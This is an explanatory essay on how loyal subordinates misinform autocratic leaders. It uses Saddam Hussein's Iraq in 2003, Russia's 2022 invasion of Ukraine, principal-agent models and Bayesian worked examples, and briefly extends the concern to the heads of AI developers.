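# How loyal subordinates misinform leaders: Iraq in 2003, Russia in 2022 and the heads of AI developers

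## The two wars and how we know what the leaders were told

Information distortion occurs when false, softened or withheld reports give a leader a wrong picture of the world. Every organisation has some of it, but the usual theory is that it is worst around rulers who choose subordinates for loyalty and punish people who bring bad news. The standard examples are Saddam Hussein's defence of Iraq against the American-led invasion of 2003 and Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The worry extends to anyone with a lot of power and a deferential staff, which now includes the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

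Both rulers had large intelligence services. Four agencies answered directly to Saddam. Putin had the Federal Security Service (FSB), which handles security inside Russia and also spied on Ukraine, and the Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR). Both men still badly misjudged the war they faced, though officials in each state had information that should have made their leader hesitate. Dylan, Gioe and Grossfeld (2023) named this puzzle in the title of their article on Putin, *The autocrat's intelligence paradox*.

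### Iraq, 2003

American, British and allied forces invaded Iraq from Kuwait on 20 March 2003 to overthrow Saddam and get rid of the weapons of mass destruction they believed he had. The fullest account of the war from the Iraqi side is the Joint Center for Operational Analysis's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). Kevin Woods led the small team that wrote it for US Joint Forces Command, after two years of work on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi leaders.

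Woods's team found that Saddam based his preparations on two assumptions, that the greatest danger to him was a coup at home and that the Americans would never fight their way to Baghdad. He reasoned that they had left Vietnam after losing 58,000 dead, whereas Iraq had lost 51,000 in a single battle against Iran. At most, he expected bombing like the four days of strikes in December 1998 and a few small ground attacks around the edges of the country.

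Saddam's fear of a coup had shaped his armed forces for decades. He practised coup-proofing, which means arranging the army and security services so that none of them can overthrow the ruler, often making them worse at fighting. He built up the Republican Guard, a better-equipped force separate from the regular army, then a Special Republican Guard, then several militias, so that his forces were too divided to organise against him. He forbade rigorous training in case an exercise turned into a coup, and even limited social contact between senior officers.

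Saddam's regime also practised loyalty-based selection, appointing and promoting people for personal reliability or kinship ahead of ability. In the Council on Foreign Relations' public talk *Saddam's Delusions*, James Lacey, who worked on the study with Woods, gave the example of the commander of the Special Republican Guard. The commander held the only post from which an officer could lead a palace overthrow, and nearly every other general thought he was an alcoholic and an idiot. Lacey said Saddam wanted someone too cowardly to plan a revolt and too stupid for other plotters to trust.

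The ground invasion surprised the whole Iraqi leadership by beginning at the same time as the bombing. Even the few officers who had expected a ground attack thought a long air campaign would come first. Commanders at the front then reported one success after another. Leaders in Baghdad could easily believe some of the good news from the south, because the US 3rd Infantry Division screened off the Euphrates cities and rarely entered them. Party officials in those cities could therefore report that militia attacks were working.

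As that division was about to push through the Karbala Gap, south-west of Baghdad, Saddam decided that its advance was a feint and that the real attack would come from Jordan. He tried to turn his forces round, and Coalition aircraft destroyed many of them on the move. On 1 April, one Republican Guard division received orders to join a final defensive line. It had begun the war with almost 14,000 troops and 550 armoured vehicles, but after air attacks and desertions it could move only 1,000 troops and 50 vehicles. Saddam's statue in central Baghdad came down on 9 April.

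### Russia, 2022

Russia attacked Ukraine from several directions on 24 February 2022. That November, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published a reconstruction of the plan in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*. Russia intended to complete the invasion in ten days, then occupy the country and annex it by August.

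Jack Watling, a RUSI researcher, wrote that the Russian presidential administration expected to capture Kyiv within 72 hours. In *Why didn't Ukraine fall?*, he reports that Washington expected the same. An Oxford paper, *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), puts the apparent target at two days, based on a text that the state news agency RIA Novosti published by accident. Moscow had planned to announce a new world order on 26 February. Neither figure is Putin's own estimate, but both suggest that the Russian government expected very little resistance.

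The opening of the invasion went partly to plan. Russian deception drew Ukrainian forces away from Kyiv, and the attackers had a twelve-to-one advantage north of the city. But the secrecy that made the deception work also left Russian units unprepared for their tasks, and the plan had no fallback. Ukraine mobilised, and two of its artillery brigades blunted the drive on the capital with massed fire. By early April the Russians had withdrawn from around Kyiv and turned to the Donbas region in the east.

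According to a RUSI study summarised in Starr FM's *Russian spies more effective than army say experts* (2023), the head of the SVR told Putin that more time was needed to prepare and asked him to delay the invasion. Putin refused. Asking for more time is not the same as predicting failure, though.

### Four explanations

A ruler can go wrong about a war in at least four ways:

1. Subordinates lied. They knew the truth, or could easily have found it, and sent up something else or nothing at all.
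2. The leader would not listen. An accurate report reached him and he set it aside.
3. Officials were never asked. The leader kept his plans to a small circle, so the people who could have corrected him had no occasion to.
4. The evidence misled everyone. Honest officials, and outsiders with no reason to flatter the ruler, drew the same wrong conclusion.

Only lying counts as information distortion. The leader's own error, his secrecy or an honest mistake by his analysts can lead to the same disaster without anyone slanting a report, so we can't infer the cause from the disaster alone.

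In practice these problems overlap. A ruler who punishes an official for an unwelcome report teaches the next official to write a different one, and a ruler who fears plots will hide his intentions from people who might have told him something useful. The problems are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Making it safe to deliver bad news does not help a leader who hears the news and dismisses it.

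Saddam's belief that Americans could not bear casualties looks like his own conviction rather than the result of lies from subordinates. He knew roughly how many Americans had died in Vietnam and drew the conclusion himself. The reports of victory from the Euphrates are more likely to have been distorted, though American forces often went around the cities, which gave some of the people sending the reports an honest reason to be confused.

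Secrecy clearly did a lot of the damage in Russia. About three months before the invasion, the CIA director, William Burns, and the American ambassador in Moscow told Nikolai Patrushev, one of Putin's hardline advisers, that they knew about the plan. Although the Kremlin now knew that Washington had found out, Putin still denied his intentions to his own troops, according to the account that Geopolitic.ro (2023) carried. Battalion commanders who didn't know a war was coming could not report that their battalions were unready for it.

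A widely shared mistake is also a plausible explanation in the Russian case. Washington also expected Kyiv to fall in 72 hours. The Ukrainian government expected political destabilisation and then a limited offensive in the Donbas. According to *Armies and Autocrats*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, most experts thought Russia's army would easily defeat Ukraine's defenders. The US government had no wish to please Putin, so the fact that he shared its forecast doesn't prove that his officials deceived him. *No War for Old Spies*, a RUSI commentary, blames the intelligence failures on outdated Soviet attitudes, which an analyst can hold in good faith.

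To show that a subordinate lied, a historian must establish both what the subordinate knew and what he told his superiors. The two wars differ greatly in how often anyone can do this.

### The Iraqi evidence

Historians know an unusual amount about Saddam's government because it collapsed in three weeks and left its files behind. Saddam recorded many of his meetings and telephone calls, and American troops took several thousand hours of recordings from government buildings in and around Baghdad. By comparison, eleven minutes of audio survive from Hitler's private meetings. *The Saddam Tapes*, by Woods, Palkki and Stout, draws on summaries of more than 2,300 hours and prints selections from 87 recordings.

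A tape is very good evidence of what people said to Saddam's face and how he answered, but not of what they knew and kept to themselves. The participants probably assumed they were being recorded, since eavesdropping was normal in that government, but Woods and his co-editors doubt that this influenced them much compared with the fear of execution. The collection is also incomplete. Many recordings start or stop in the middle of a conversation. The editors found no catalogue, so nobody can tell what is missing, and the regime destroyed records on its most sensitive subjects, including weapons of mass destruction. On one tape Saddam orders his staff to turn the recorder off before he talks about people missing since the 1991 war. The editors sensibly warn against drawing definitive conclusions about any topic from this material, but summaries of the tapes tend to omit the warning.

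The paper records are far more numerous. By the time Woods's team was writing, a processing centre in Qatar held almost 600,000 captured files, of which the team used nearly 700. A dated document can prove that a report went up the chain, and when, but someone first has to work out whether it is a draft and whether anyone senior read it. Even then, the document doesn't show what the sender was thinking. On 29 March 2003, the Iraqi Intelligence Service passed on word from "Jordanian drivers" that about 10,000 Israeli soldiers were waiting in Jordan to attack. The report fitted Saddam's theory about Jordan, and the officer who forwarded it may have been telling Saddam what he wanted to hear or may have had bad sources.

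Interviews are supposed to fill that gap, since a captured general can explain what he really thought, but he also has every reason to explain it in a way that helps him. The Iraq Survey Group, the large American-led team that searched for Saddam's weapons, acknowledged this problem in the 2004 Duelfer Report, named after the group's head, Charles Duelfer. According to a note on method in its chapter on Saddam's decisions, *Regime Strategic Intent*, detainees worried about prosecution and would not incriminate themselves. Many blamed people who could not contradict them because they were dead, had fled or were still at large. Others offered only what the interrogators already knew.

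The group set detainees written homework, compared their answers with what others said about them, and confronted them with documents. When analysts showed Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan a captured document on his part in allocating oil contracts, he gave them details of the corruption. On some subjects, though, the group could question only a few senior men, and it admitted that its findings there rested on their perspectives.

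Witnesses could easily blame false reporting on people who had died. Saddam's son Qusay, who oversaw much of the security apparatus, died in July 2003, before most of the interviews, so any claim that he deceived Saddam needs support from a document or an independent witness. Defeated generals also have a reason to say that everyone was too frightened to speak, because it partly excuses them, though it may well be true. Woods's team had most confidence in General Raad Hamdani, who commanded a Republican Guard corps and gave five interviews totalling more than 20 hours. It found him honest as far as his memory allowed. It had least confidence in Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali", whose memory was excellent except about his own actions. For most other witnesses, the team accepted the judgment of US government interrogators and corroborated what it could.

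### The Russian evidence

Nothing comparable exists for Russia. No army has captured the Kremlin's files, and outside investigators cannot spend 20 hours interviewing the people who briefed Putin. The available evidence comes largely from Ukraine and its allies, who are parties to the war.

The RUSI study of November 2022 relied on data from the Ukrainian General Staff, much of which could not be made public, and its researchers asked readers to treat the study as testimony rather than academic work. They concluded that the Russian armed forces reward dishonest reporting, which is a claim about the institution and not about any particular message to Putin. RUSI's *Putin is trying to silence those who tell of the war's horrors* (2022) notes that the researchers also obtained copies of orders given to Russian units before and during the launch, the closest equivalent to the Iraqi files. The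 orders included killing Ukraine's executive leadership and seizing parliament, so they are solid evidence of what the planners intended, but they don't show who had persuaded the planners that this would work.

Intercepts and leaked messages tell us more about what individuals believed. An August 2022 Washington Post investigation by Miller and Belton, *Russia's spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed*, found that shortly before the invasion, senior FSB officers told informants in Kyiv to leave the city and leave their house keys behind. It seems unlikely that the officers would have done this if they privately expected to lose. If they were misinforming the Kremlin, they were probably mistaken themselves.

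But the summary in RealClearInvestigations' *Russia* (2022) noted that the reporters' material came from Ukrainian and other security services. Those services decide what to release, and they have an interest in making the FSB look incompetent and Putin look deceived, so even genuine messages can be selected in a misleading way. The Ukrainian and Western officials who spoke to the reporters couldn't settle the central question either. In the extract that Hot Air (2022) reprinted, they allowed that FSB analysts might have failed to grasp how hard Ukraine would fight, which would be ordinary error, or might have understood it perfectly well, in which case the reports to Putin could have been distorted.

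Exiled Russian journalists have contacts that foreign researchers lack. The investigative outlet IStories reported that Putin gets most of his knowledge of events from the FSB's Fifth Service, the branch under Sergey Beseda that gathered intelligence on Ukraine (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *IStories*, 2022). It also reported that the service's officers were known for "selling air" instead of providing reliable data. This is about as direct an accusation of distortion as anyone has made, but it depends on sources that readers can't check, and people who describe a rival department's incompetence may hold grudges against it.

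RUSI's second study, from March 2023, drew on Ukrainian intelligence officials, intercepted communications and research on the ground. In RUSI's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023), its researchers described a systemic habit in the Russian services of exaggerating successes and hiding weaknesses from superiors. For example, Russian spies had told their superiors that a network of agents in Ukraine would actively help an invasion. This is the strongest evidence on the Russian side of distortion inside the services. The evidence of what the superiors then told Putin comes mostly from anonymous sources.

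## Why a loyal subordinate misreports: models and a worked example

Russian spies who exaggerated their successes endangered a war that their own careers depended on. Social scientists usually treat such misreporting as a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when you cannot fully observe what they know or do. They build simple mathematical models of a few actors, each with their own goals and private information, and work out how sensible people would behave in that position.

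Three of these models bear on why rulers hear false reports. Only one, by the economist Canice Prendergast, is directly about telling the boss what he wants to hear. The other two explain why the people around a nervous ruler tend to be mediocre, and it takes an extra step to get from that to false reports.

### Paying people to agree

A yes-man reports what he thinks his superior believes instead of what he has found. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that ordinary performance pay can produce this behaviour, even without cowardice or a bullying boss.

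The economist Robin Hanson set out the logic in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss wants to estimate something, such as the best design for a part. An employee can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate will be. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true answer, the boss can only judge the employee's estimate by comparing it with his own or with those of other employees, so he pays more when they are close. This encourages work, because careful estimates tend to be close to the truth and the boss's estimate usually is too. But the employee can earn even more by finding out what the boss thinks and repeating it.

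Suppose a general believes that 80 of the 100 tanks at a depot would start. An inspector goes there and finds that only 40 would. If the general rates his inspectors by how closely they agree with him, an inspector who knows his opinion should write 80. Because the inspector visited the depot, his report looks like confirmation, but it only repeats the general's guess.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest, and that the urge to conform makes centralised decision-making more likely. However, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can get an employee both to work hard and to report truthfully. Such contracts probably help less in dictatorships, because a contract changes behaviour only if the employee trusts the boss to honour it,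 and an official who can't sue his ruler has little reason to trust him.

Hanson himself objects that real bosses don't behave like the one in the model. A boss who wanted honest estimates would hide his opinion until the last moment and stop his employees from comparing notes. Bosses with yes-men usually make their views clear instead. Hanson suggests that they may be showing dominance, or may want to impress their own bosses, who would think less of a manager whose staff disagree with him. He extends the second explanation to chief executives, who have to impress investors, customers and suppliers. A dictator has fewer people to impress, so dominance seems the better explanation in his case.

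The assumption that nobody ever learns the true answer also fails in a war, because someone eventually tries to start the tanks. This restrains the inspector only if he expects the war to happen and expects someone to remember his report. The worst penalty in Prendergast's model of a firm is lower pay, whereas an inspector who might go to prison for the wrong number has a much stronger reason to find out the right one.

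### Hiring advisers who can't see the plot

The loyalty-competence trade-off is the claim that able subordinates are also more dangerous, so insecure rulers prefer mediocre ones. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published the standard model of it, *Dictators and Their Viziers*, in 2011. Scott Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits them with the first model of the trade-off in autocracies. Sonin explained in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* that competent people change sides sooner because they notice a leader's weaknesses sooner. His example was Hitler, who replaced professional commanders in the last months of the war with old comrades from the founding of the Nazi Party.

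Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, rebuilt the model in a more general form. Each round goes like this:

1. The ruler picks an adviser and decides how competent he should be. Competence is the probability, θ, that the adviser correctly reads whether the ruler is in danger. It runs from one half, which is no better than a coin toss, up to certainty.
2. The ruler is either vulnerable to a challenger or safe, and doesn't know which. The adviser gets his reading and also learns privately what reward he could expect if the challenger won.
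3. The adviser tells the ruler that he is vulnerable or that he is safe.
4. The ruler either takes costly precautions or does without them. He falls only if he was vulnerable and took none.
5. The winner finds out what the adviser really saw. A ruler who survives pays an honest adviser his wage and punishes a liar. A victorious challenger pays the reward.

An adviser who sees no danger gains nothing by inventing some. The lie that might pay is to tell a ruler who looks vulnerable that he is safe. The adviser will tell it if the reward, R, is large enough:

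R > w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

Here w is the wage, π is the punishment and q is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable in any given round. The fraction at the end is the odds that the adviser's alarming reading is a mistake. For an adviser who is never mistaken, the fraction is zero, so he will betray the ruler for anything more than his wage.

In an invented example, the ruler is vulnerable one time in five, and the punishment is as bad as losing nine wages. An adviser who is right 95% of the time and sees danger can be 83% sure that it's real, so he will lie for a little over three wages. An adviser who is right 75% of the time can be only 43% sure. He has much more reason to fear that the ruler will survive and punish him, so he won't lie for less than about fourteen wages.

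Suppose that half of all challengers can offer three wages and only one in twenty-five can offer fourteen. The ruler with the able adviser has a 10.5% chance of falling in each round, mostly through betrayal. With the mediocre adviser the chance is 5.6%, nearly all of it through honest mistakes. The mediocre adviser is safer although he is wrong five times as often. His drawback is that he leads the ruler to take precautions in about 34% of rounds, compared with about 12% for the able adviser.

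Egorov and Sonin proved that a ruler will choose a less competent adviser when he has more to lose and when precautions are easy to take. They base a theory of decline on this result. A ruler who kills his rivals faces fewer challengers, but he can expect the same treatment if he loses power. With more at stake, he hires more loyal but less competent people and ends up in what they call an "informational bubble". If he has two advisers who get independent readings, each needs a larger bribe to lie, because his lie will probably fail if the other tells the truth. The ruler can therefore choose abler people, but higher stakes still make him choose less competent ones.

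Saddam's wish for a Special Republican Guard commander too dim to plot with fits this theory almost perfectly. But in the model, the able traitor is the one who lies. The loyal but mediocre subordinate tells the ruler exactly what he believes and is wrong, which counts as honest error rather than information distortion. Egorov and Sonin seem to accept this. They attribute the disasters they discuss, including Putin's decision to invade, to inner circles that failed to warn the ruler, not to treason.

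The adviser's task in the model also differs from what Putin needed to know. The adviser only has to judge whether the ruler is about to fall, and someone could be hopeless at spotting conspiracies but good at counting working tanks, or the reverse. Egorov and Sonin say that poor advisers will also give poor advice on matters that don't threaten the ruler's survival. That is plausible, but it assumes the advisers are dull in general, and a careful ruler would look for people who are dull only about politics. Sonin called the original a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but poor for precise forecasts.

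### Subordinates with nowhere else to go

Bribes from a challenger are one reason for a subordinate to be disloyal. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, started from a more ordinary one, the subordinate's career prospects after the dictator falls.

In each period of Zakharov's model, the dictator hires either a competent or an incompetent subordinate for some task, such as running the economy. The subordinate then decides how loyal to be, and his loyalty determines the dictator's chance of surviving. A subordinate who is out of work may get a job from the next dictator.

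It follows that less competent subordinates will be more loyal, and it is easy to see why. Suppose a minister's job is worth 100 to him. If an able minister has a 60% chance of working for the next regime, the fall of this one costs him 40. A mediocre minister with a 10% chance loses 90, so he will do a lot more to keep the dictator in power. (Staff at an AI developer, whom rival companies would happily hire, are closer to the able minister.)

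In Zakharov's model, dictators who care a lot about economic performance hire more competent people and don't last as long. Dictators who put more weight on the future hire incompetents more often, because they also care more about staying in power. The model also explains why dictators who stay in power longer don't have better economic records.

Some evidence from real governments points the same way. *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, an economics paper on cabinet ministers in postcolonial sub-Saharan Africa, finds that ministers' risk of dismissal rose at first, as they gained the standing to mount a coup, and fell once they had settled into the regime. The paper attributes much of the lack of competence in these cabinets to leaders' fear for their own survival. Dismissal patterns can't show what the ministers told their presidents, though.

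In the main argument of Zakharov's model, nobody reports anything to the dictator. Loyalty there means working for the dictator's survival. A loyal person with no other prospects would seem to be the most honest adviser, because he would fall with the regime.

### When the subordinate is the threat

In the models so far, the danger comes from an outside challenger. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a theory in which the ruler's own agent can seize power, and then faces the same problem of whom to hire. The main trade-off, according to the abstract in the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics' *Models of Autocracy* (2026), is that competent agents bring the ruler more money and power but are more likely to attempt a coup, partly because they would be better at holding on to power afterwards.

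Gehlbach names the results after historical rulers. A ruler too inept to be confident of winning a power struggle will do without a deputy, as Idi Amin did in Uganda, where he often served as his own defence minister. Most rulers who hire a deputy will choose one of middling ability. Gehlbach's example is Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov, whom Trotsky called "mediocrity personified". Very able rulers can safely hire very able deputies, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, although he was also lucky that İnönü was available.

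This corrects the cruder version of the trade-off, in which dictators simply want idiots. It also complicates the point about outside options. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, an earlier abstract by Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), observes that in a dictatorship a coup may be a subordinate's only way out, because resigning can itself mean prison or death. Being unable to resign safely may make a mediocre subordinate docile, but a capable one might decide he has to strike first. Here too, the agent supplies the ruler with income and control. The theory is about whom rulers appoint and does not cover false reports.

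### Why a loyal official would still lie

We still need to explain why the loyal official, who wants the regime to survive, would hide something that threatens it. The simplest explanation is that speaking up harms him alone and right away, while the benefits are shared, uncertain and late.

Suppose an official knows that the army isn't ready for a war the ruler is planning. He thinks the war would have an even chance of bringing down the regime and ruining him, and that an honest report would have a 5% chance of changing the ruler's mind and a 30% chance of ending his own career. Speaking up would cut his risk of ruin through defeat by 2.5 percentage points but expose him to a 30% risk of ruin next week. He'll keep quiet, however devoted he is. Twenty officials who spoke up together might well change the ruler's mind, but each of them is deciding alone.

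This also connects Zakharov's result with Prendergast's. A subordinate with poor outside options has more to lose from an angry boss, so he has more reason to repeat the boss's opinions. Choosing people for loyalty can therefore make reports worse because the people chosen are less capable and more afraid of losing their jobs.

### What a leader should believe

Suppose a leader wants to know whether his army is ready for war. Before hearing from anyone, he puts the probability that it is at 0.70. He sends an inspector who reports honestly and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the army is ready.

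Bayes' rule is the way to update a belief on new evidence. Of 100 leaders in this position, 70 would have armies that are ready, and their inspectors would say so in 56 cases. The other 30 would have armies that aren't, and their inspectors would wrongly say "ready" in 6 cases. So 62 leaders would hear "ready", and 56 of them would have a ready army. A leader who hears "ready" from an honest inspector should therefore raise his confidence to 56/62, or about 0.90. One who hears "not ready" should lower it to about 0.37.

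Now suppose four layers of officials stand between the inspector and the leader. Each layer always passes on good news, but passes on bad news only half the time and otherwise turns it into good news. The chance that a bad finding survives all four layers is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16. Of the 30 leaders with unready armies, 28 or 29 will hear "ready", as will 69 of the 70 whose armies are ready. Hearing "ready" therefore gives a leader almost no information, since it raises the justified confidence that the army is ready only from 0.70 to 0.71.

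More agencies help only if they do their own analysis. Suppose five honest agencies, each right 80% of the time and making independent mistakes, all report "ready". Each report multiplies the odds by four, so together they multiply them by 1,024 and raise the leader's confidence from 0.70 to more than 0.999. If the agencies just copy his existing view, their agreement gives him no new information, and his confidence should stay at 0.70.

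| Who says "ready" | Confidence this justifies | Confidence of a leader who takes every report as honest and independent |
|---|---|---|
| One honest inspector | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One honest inspector, through four layers that each suppress half the bad news | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Five honest, independent agencies | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Five agencies that copy the leader | 0.70 | over 0.99 |

Unanimity should make the leader suspicious. With these numbers, five honest agencies that are each right 80% of the time would all say "ready" only about 23% of the time, whereas five agencies copying the leader would always say it. If he initially thought honesty and copying equally likely, a unanimous "ready" should make him about 81% sure that the agencies are copying him. Overall, he should be only about 76% confident that his army is ready.

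### Why lying alone doesn't explain overconfidence

A leader who knows how his officials treat bad news can correct for it. When they report "ready", he remembers that they would have said so in almost any case, and his confidence barely rises. Their lying makes such reports nearly useless, but if he understands exactly how they lie, no amount of it can make him overconfident on average. The rare warning that gets through lowers his confidence enough to offset the small increases from all the good news.

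Gehlbach and three co-authors applied the same rule to public support. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, start from the economist Ronald Wintrobe's argument that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think of him. In their model, citizens always praise a popular ruler, and sometimes praise an unpopular one out of fear. If p is the ruler's initial probability of being popular and q is the chance that an unpopular ruler hears praise anyway, then after hearing praise he should believe he is popular with probability

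p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose that p, the probability that a ruler is popular before he hears any praise, is 0.70. If no one fears him, praise proves that he is popular. If half of unpopular rulers hear praise, a ruler who hears it has a 0.82 probability of being popular. If nine in ten do, the probability is 0.72.

In the rest of the model, the ruler uses that knowledge to decide whether to call out his security forces, which is a burden and may be unnecessary, or take the praise at face value and risk losing power. In a very repressive state, mobilising is only a small burden and nobody believes the praise, so he mobilises. In a mildly repressive one, the praise is likely to be genuine and he can relax. In between, he may risk taking the praise at face value.

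Gehlbach and his co-authors' example of a lost gamble is Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator who addressed a hastily assembled crowd in Bucharest in December 1989, expecting support. The crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days. But I am not sure "gamble" is the right word. They describe the shock on Ceaușescu's face and say he was apparently oblivious of his unpopularity. A man who has knowingly taken a risk may be upset when it goes wrong, but he shouldn't be astonished, so Ceaușescu looks more like someone who had never applied the formula.

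Lying can still cause a disaster without making the leader overconfident. Suppose a leader will go to war if he thinks his army is at least 65% likely to be ready. Out of 100 such leaders with honest inspectors, only 6 will attack with an army that isn't ready, because the inspectors will warn the other 24 whose armies aren't ready. With the four layers between the inspectors and the leader, 28 or 29 will. They are all about 71% confident, which isn't an overestimate, but the warnings that would have stopped most of them never arrived. Lying alone can't explain an attack by a leader who needed to be nearly certain.

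We can get that leader by assuming that he knows his officials lie but underestimates how much. If he thinks each layer suppresses only one bad report in ten, when it actually suppresses one in two, he will be 0.81 confident on hearing "ready", instead of the 0.71 that the true rate justifies. A small error about each layer becomes a larger one because he repeats it for all four. But he could detect the suppression without an informant by noticing how rarely he gets bad news. Honest inspectors with these error rates would report "not ready" about 38 times in 100, and after four layers of suppression he will hear it only two or three times.

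A subordinate may also misreport because he wants to believe the good news. The economist Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who enjoy looking forward to a good future and dread a bad one, and who therefore have a motive to ignore or forget warnings. In the model, denial spreads when it harms other people and limits itself when it helps them. If your colleagues' wishful thinking is leading the organisation into disaster, the truth becomes more painful to face, so you are more tempted to deny it too. In such a group nobody has to lie to the leader, because he shares their delusion.

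The leader's starting point, 0.70 in the example, may itself come from years of earlier reports that he took too seriously. A leader can discount this morning's briefing and still rely on a belief that the same officials gave him a decade ago.

This makes it harder to blame a leader's confidence on his subordinates, because we need some reason to think he trusted them as well as evidence that they lied. That is awkward for the usual picture of dictators as both deeply suspicious and easily fooled. In his Moscow Times column, published about nine years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sonin judged from two news conferences that Putin was already fed up with the inadequate and sometimes false information his subordinates gave him. That is only an impression, but if it was right, Putin had good reason to discount what they told him in 2022.

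## What Saddam Hussein was told about his army, 1995 to 2002

Saddam knew that his subordinates tended to lie to him. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he used to check their claims by touring his forces, but he was doing this much less by 1998. His personal secretary later said that Saddam was largely unaware of the army's weaknesses by 2003. He seems to have been both deeply suspicious and easily fooled, and his officers' fears help explain how.

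### The purge and the health minister

On 22 July 1979, six days after he became president, Saddam gathered leading members of the ruling Ba'ath Party in a Baghdad hall to hear about a plot against him. A colleague who showed marks of torture confessed and named his fellow conspirators, and guards led them out one by one. Those still seated began shouting their loyalty to Saddam.

Accounts disagree about how many died in the 1979 purge. The US Joint Center for Operational Analysis says Saddam executed all 66 accused men. The Conversation's *Saddam Hussein* (2019) gives 50 names, in a room of about a hundred people. Wikiwand's *1979 Ba'ath Party Purge* gives 68 arrests and 21 executions. Since 66 is close to 68, the Joint Center may have counted nearly everyone arrested as dead, although Tariq Aziz, Saddam's long-serving foreign policy adviser, also told interrogators that Saddam "executed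 them all". The Joint Center's claim that the dead men's replacements supplied the firing squads comes from one source.

The motive is also in dispute. Saddam accused the men of conspiring with Syria. The American team thought he was removing colleagues who might one day oppose him, while according to Wikiwand most of them had already opposed his takeover from the previous president. In all three accounts the victims were real or supposed rivals, and none had brought him bad news. The survivors learned from the purge that they could be killed if accused of disloyalty, but not that they could be killed for an honest report.

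The 1982 killing of the health minister, Riyad al-Ani, came closer to teaching that. The war with Iran was going badly, and Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice on how to end it. Al-Ani suggested that he step down for a while and return after a peace settlement. Saddam had him taken away and, the next day, had his dismembered body delivered to his wife. Both of the big American reports on Saddam's government include this story, but both got it from Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, later the minister of military industry. Huwaysh was a relative of al-Ani's, so he was well placed to know and had good reason to hate Saddam. If his account is right, a minister could be killed for candid advice even when Saddam had asked for it.

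Officers who gave unwelcome military advice were punished less severely. Officers told each other about a brigadier who had spent over a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraqi ones. In September 1990 the army chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, warned that Iraq would lose a war with America over Kuwait. Saddam ended the meeting before al-Khazraji had finished speaking, and later dismissed him. In October 1994 Saddam announced that Iraq would invade Kuwait again, and several Republican Guard division commanders gently told him that their forces could not yet fight the Americans. He reportedly considered imprisoning the most outspoken commander, but only told him not to read so much.

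None of these men was killed for giving a pessimistic report about the army. But senior officers had heard rumours that anyone who contradicted Saddam faced summary execution, and they had to decide whether to speak based on the penalty they expected. Saddam could therefore frighten the entire officer corps with a few well-known cruelties, even though most had nothing to do with military reporting.

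### Who got the commands

Saddam wanted relatives in charge of the troops best placed to overthrow him. In 2001 he put his younger son, Qusay, at the head of the Republican Guard. On a tape from August 1995, a senior officer was already thanking Qusay, as the Guard's "honorable supervisor", for inspecting its kitchens and sleeping quarters. Qusay's military experience was a short spell at the Iranian front in 1984, where he saw little or no fighting. The defence minister, Sultan Hashim, said that Qusay understood only simple military things, as a civilian would.

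The Guard's director general of staff said any commander who told Qusay the truth "would lose his head". The Joint Center for Operational Analysis thought the generals' complaints about Qusay were too simple, because many of his advisers were unqualified and the qualified ones often kept quiet when they had the chance to speak.

Barzan Abd al-Ghafur, a cousin of Saddam, commanded the Special Republican Guard, a force of about 15,000 men. For most of the period it was the only force that Saddam allowed into Baghdad. James Lacey, who described Barzan as an idiot and a coward, attributed his appointment to those traits, and Sultan Hashim gave the Americans much the same explanation.

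This is a colleague's guess at Saddam's reasons, and the American team cites no tape or document in which Saddam explains them. Barzan's account fits the guess fairly well, though. He said that Saddam called him back from holiday, gave him the command on six months' probation and left him no choice. He was "sick at the idea" because he thought it the most dangerous job in the regime. American planners had assumed that officers closer to Saddam were more capable as well as more loyal, so they expected Barzan to be an excellent soldier.

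Sultan Hashim was an excellent soldier. In a forty-year career he had commanded two brigades, three divisions and at least two corps, and one colleague called him a "mountain of morals". Yet when more junior officers questioned Saddam's new plan for the defence of Iraq, he said nothing. General Raad Hamdani, the Republican Guard corps commander whose testimony the American team trusted most, thought him an honourable man who had given up his judgement to keep Saddam's favour. His silence suggests that mediocre appointments don't fully explain the bad reports, since even an able officer gave Saddam no warning.

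Saddam did sometimes appoint able people. In 1997 he brought Huwaysh back after nine years out of favour to rescue the failing military industries, and Huwaysh did so. *Regime Strategic Intent* suggests Saddam gave him so much freedom because the factories did not threaten his rule as the army did. This roughly fits the theory of the loyalty-competence trade-off, which predicts that a ruler gives up competence only where a competent subordinate could betray him.

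In Hamdani's own corps, kinship with Saddam gave a commander more freedom. The commander of the Baghdad Division could move only small units without permission from headquarters, where staff officers who had never visited his sector fixed the positions of even his smallest units. The commander of the Al-Nida Division, whose father was Saddam's cousin, ran his own training, moved a brigade to a new garrison, held urban warfare drills and contacted other divisional commanders directly during the war. When interviewers asked him to explain the difference, he said he was from Tikrit, Saddam's home region, and the others were not. The Baghdad Division's commander gave the same explanation. Al-Nida also guarded the road from Iran, which probably explains some of its superior equipment but not its commander's freedom.

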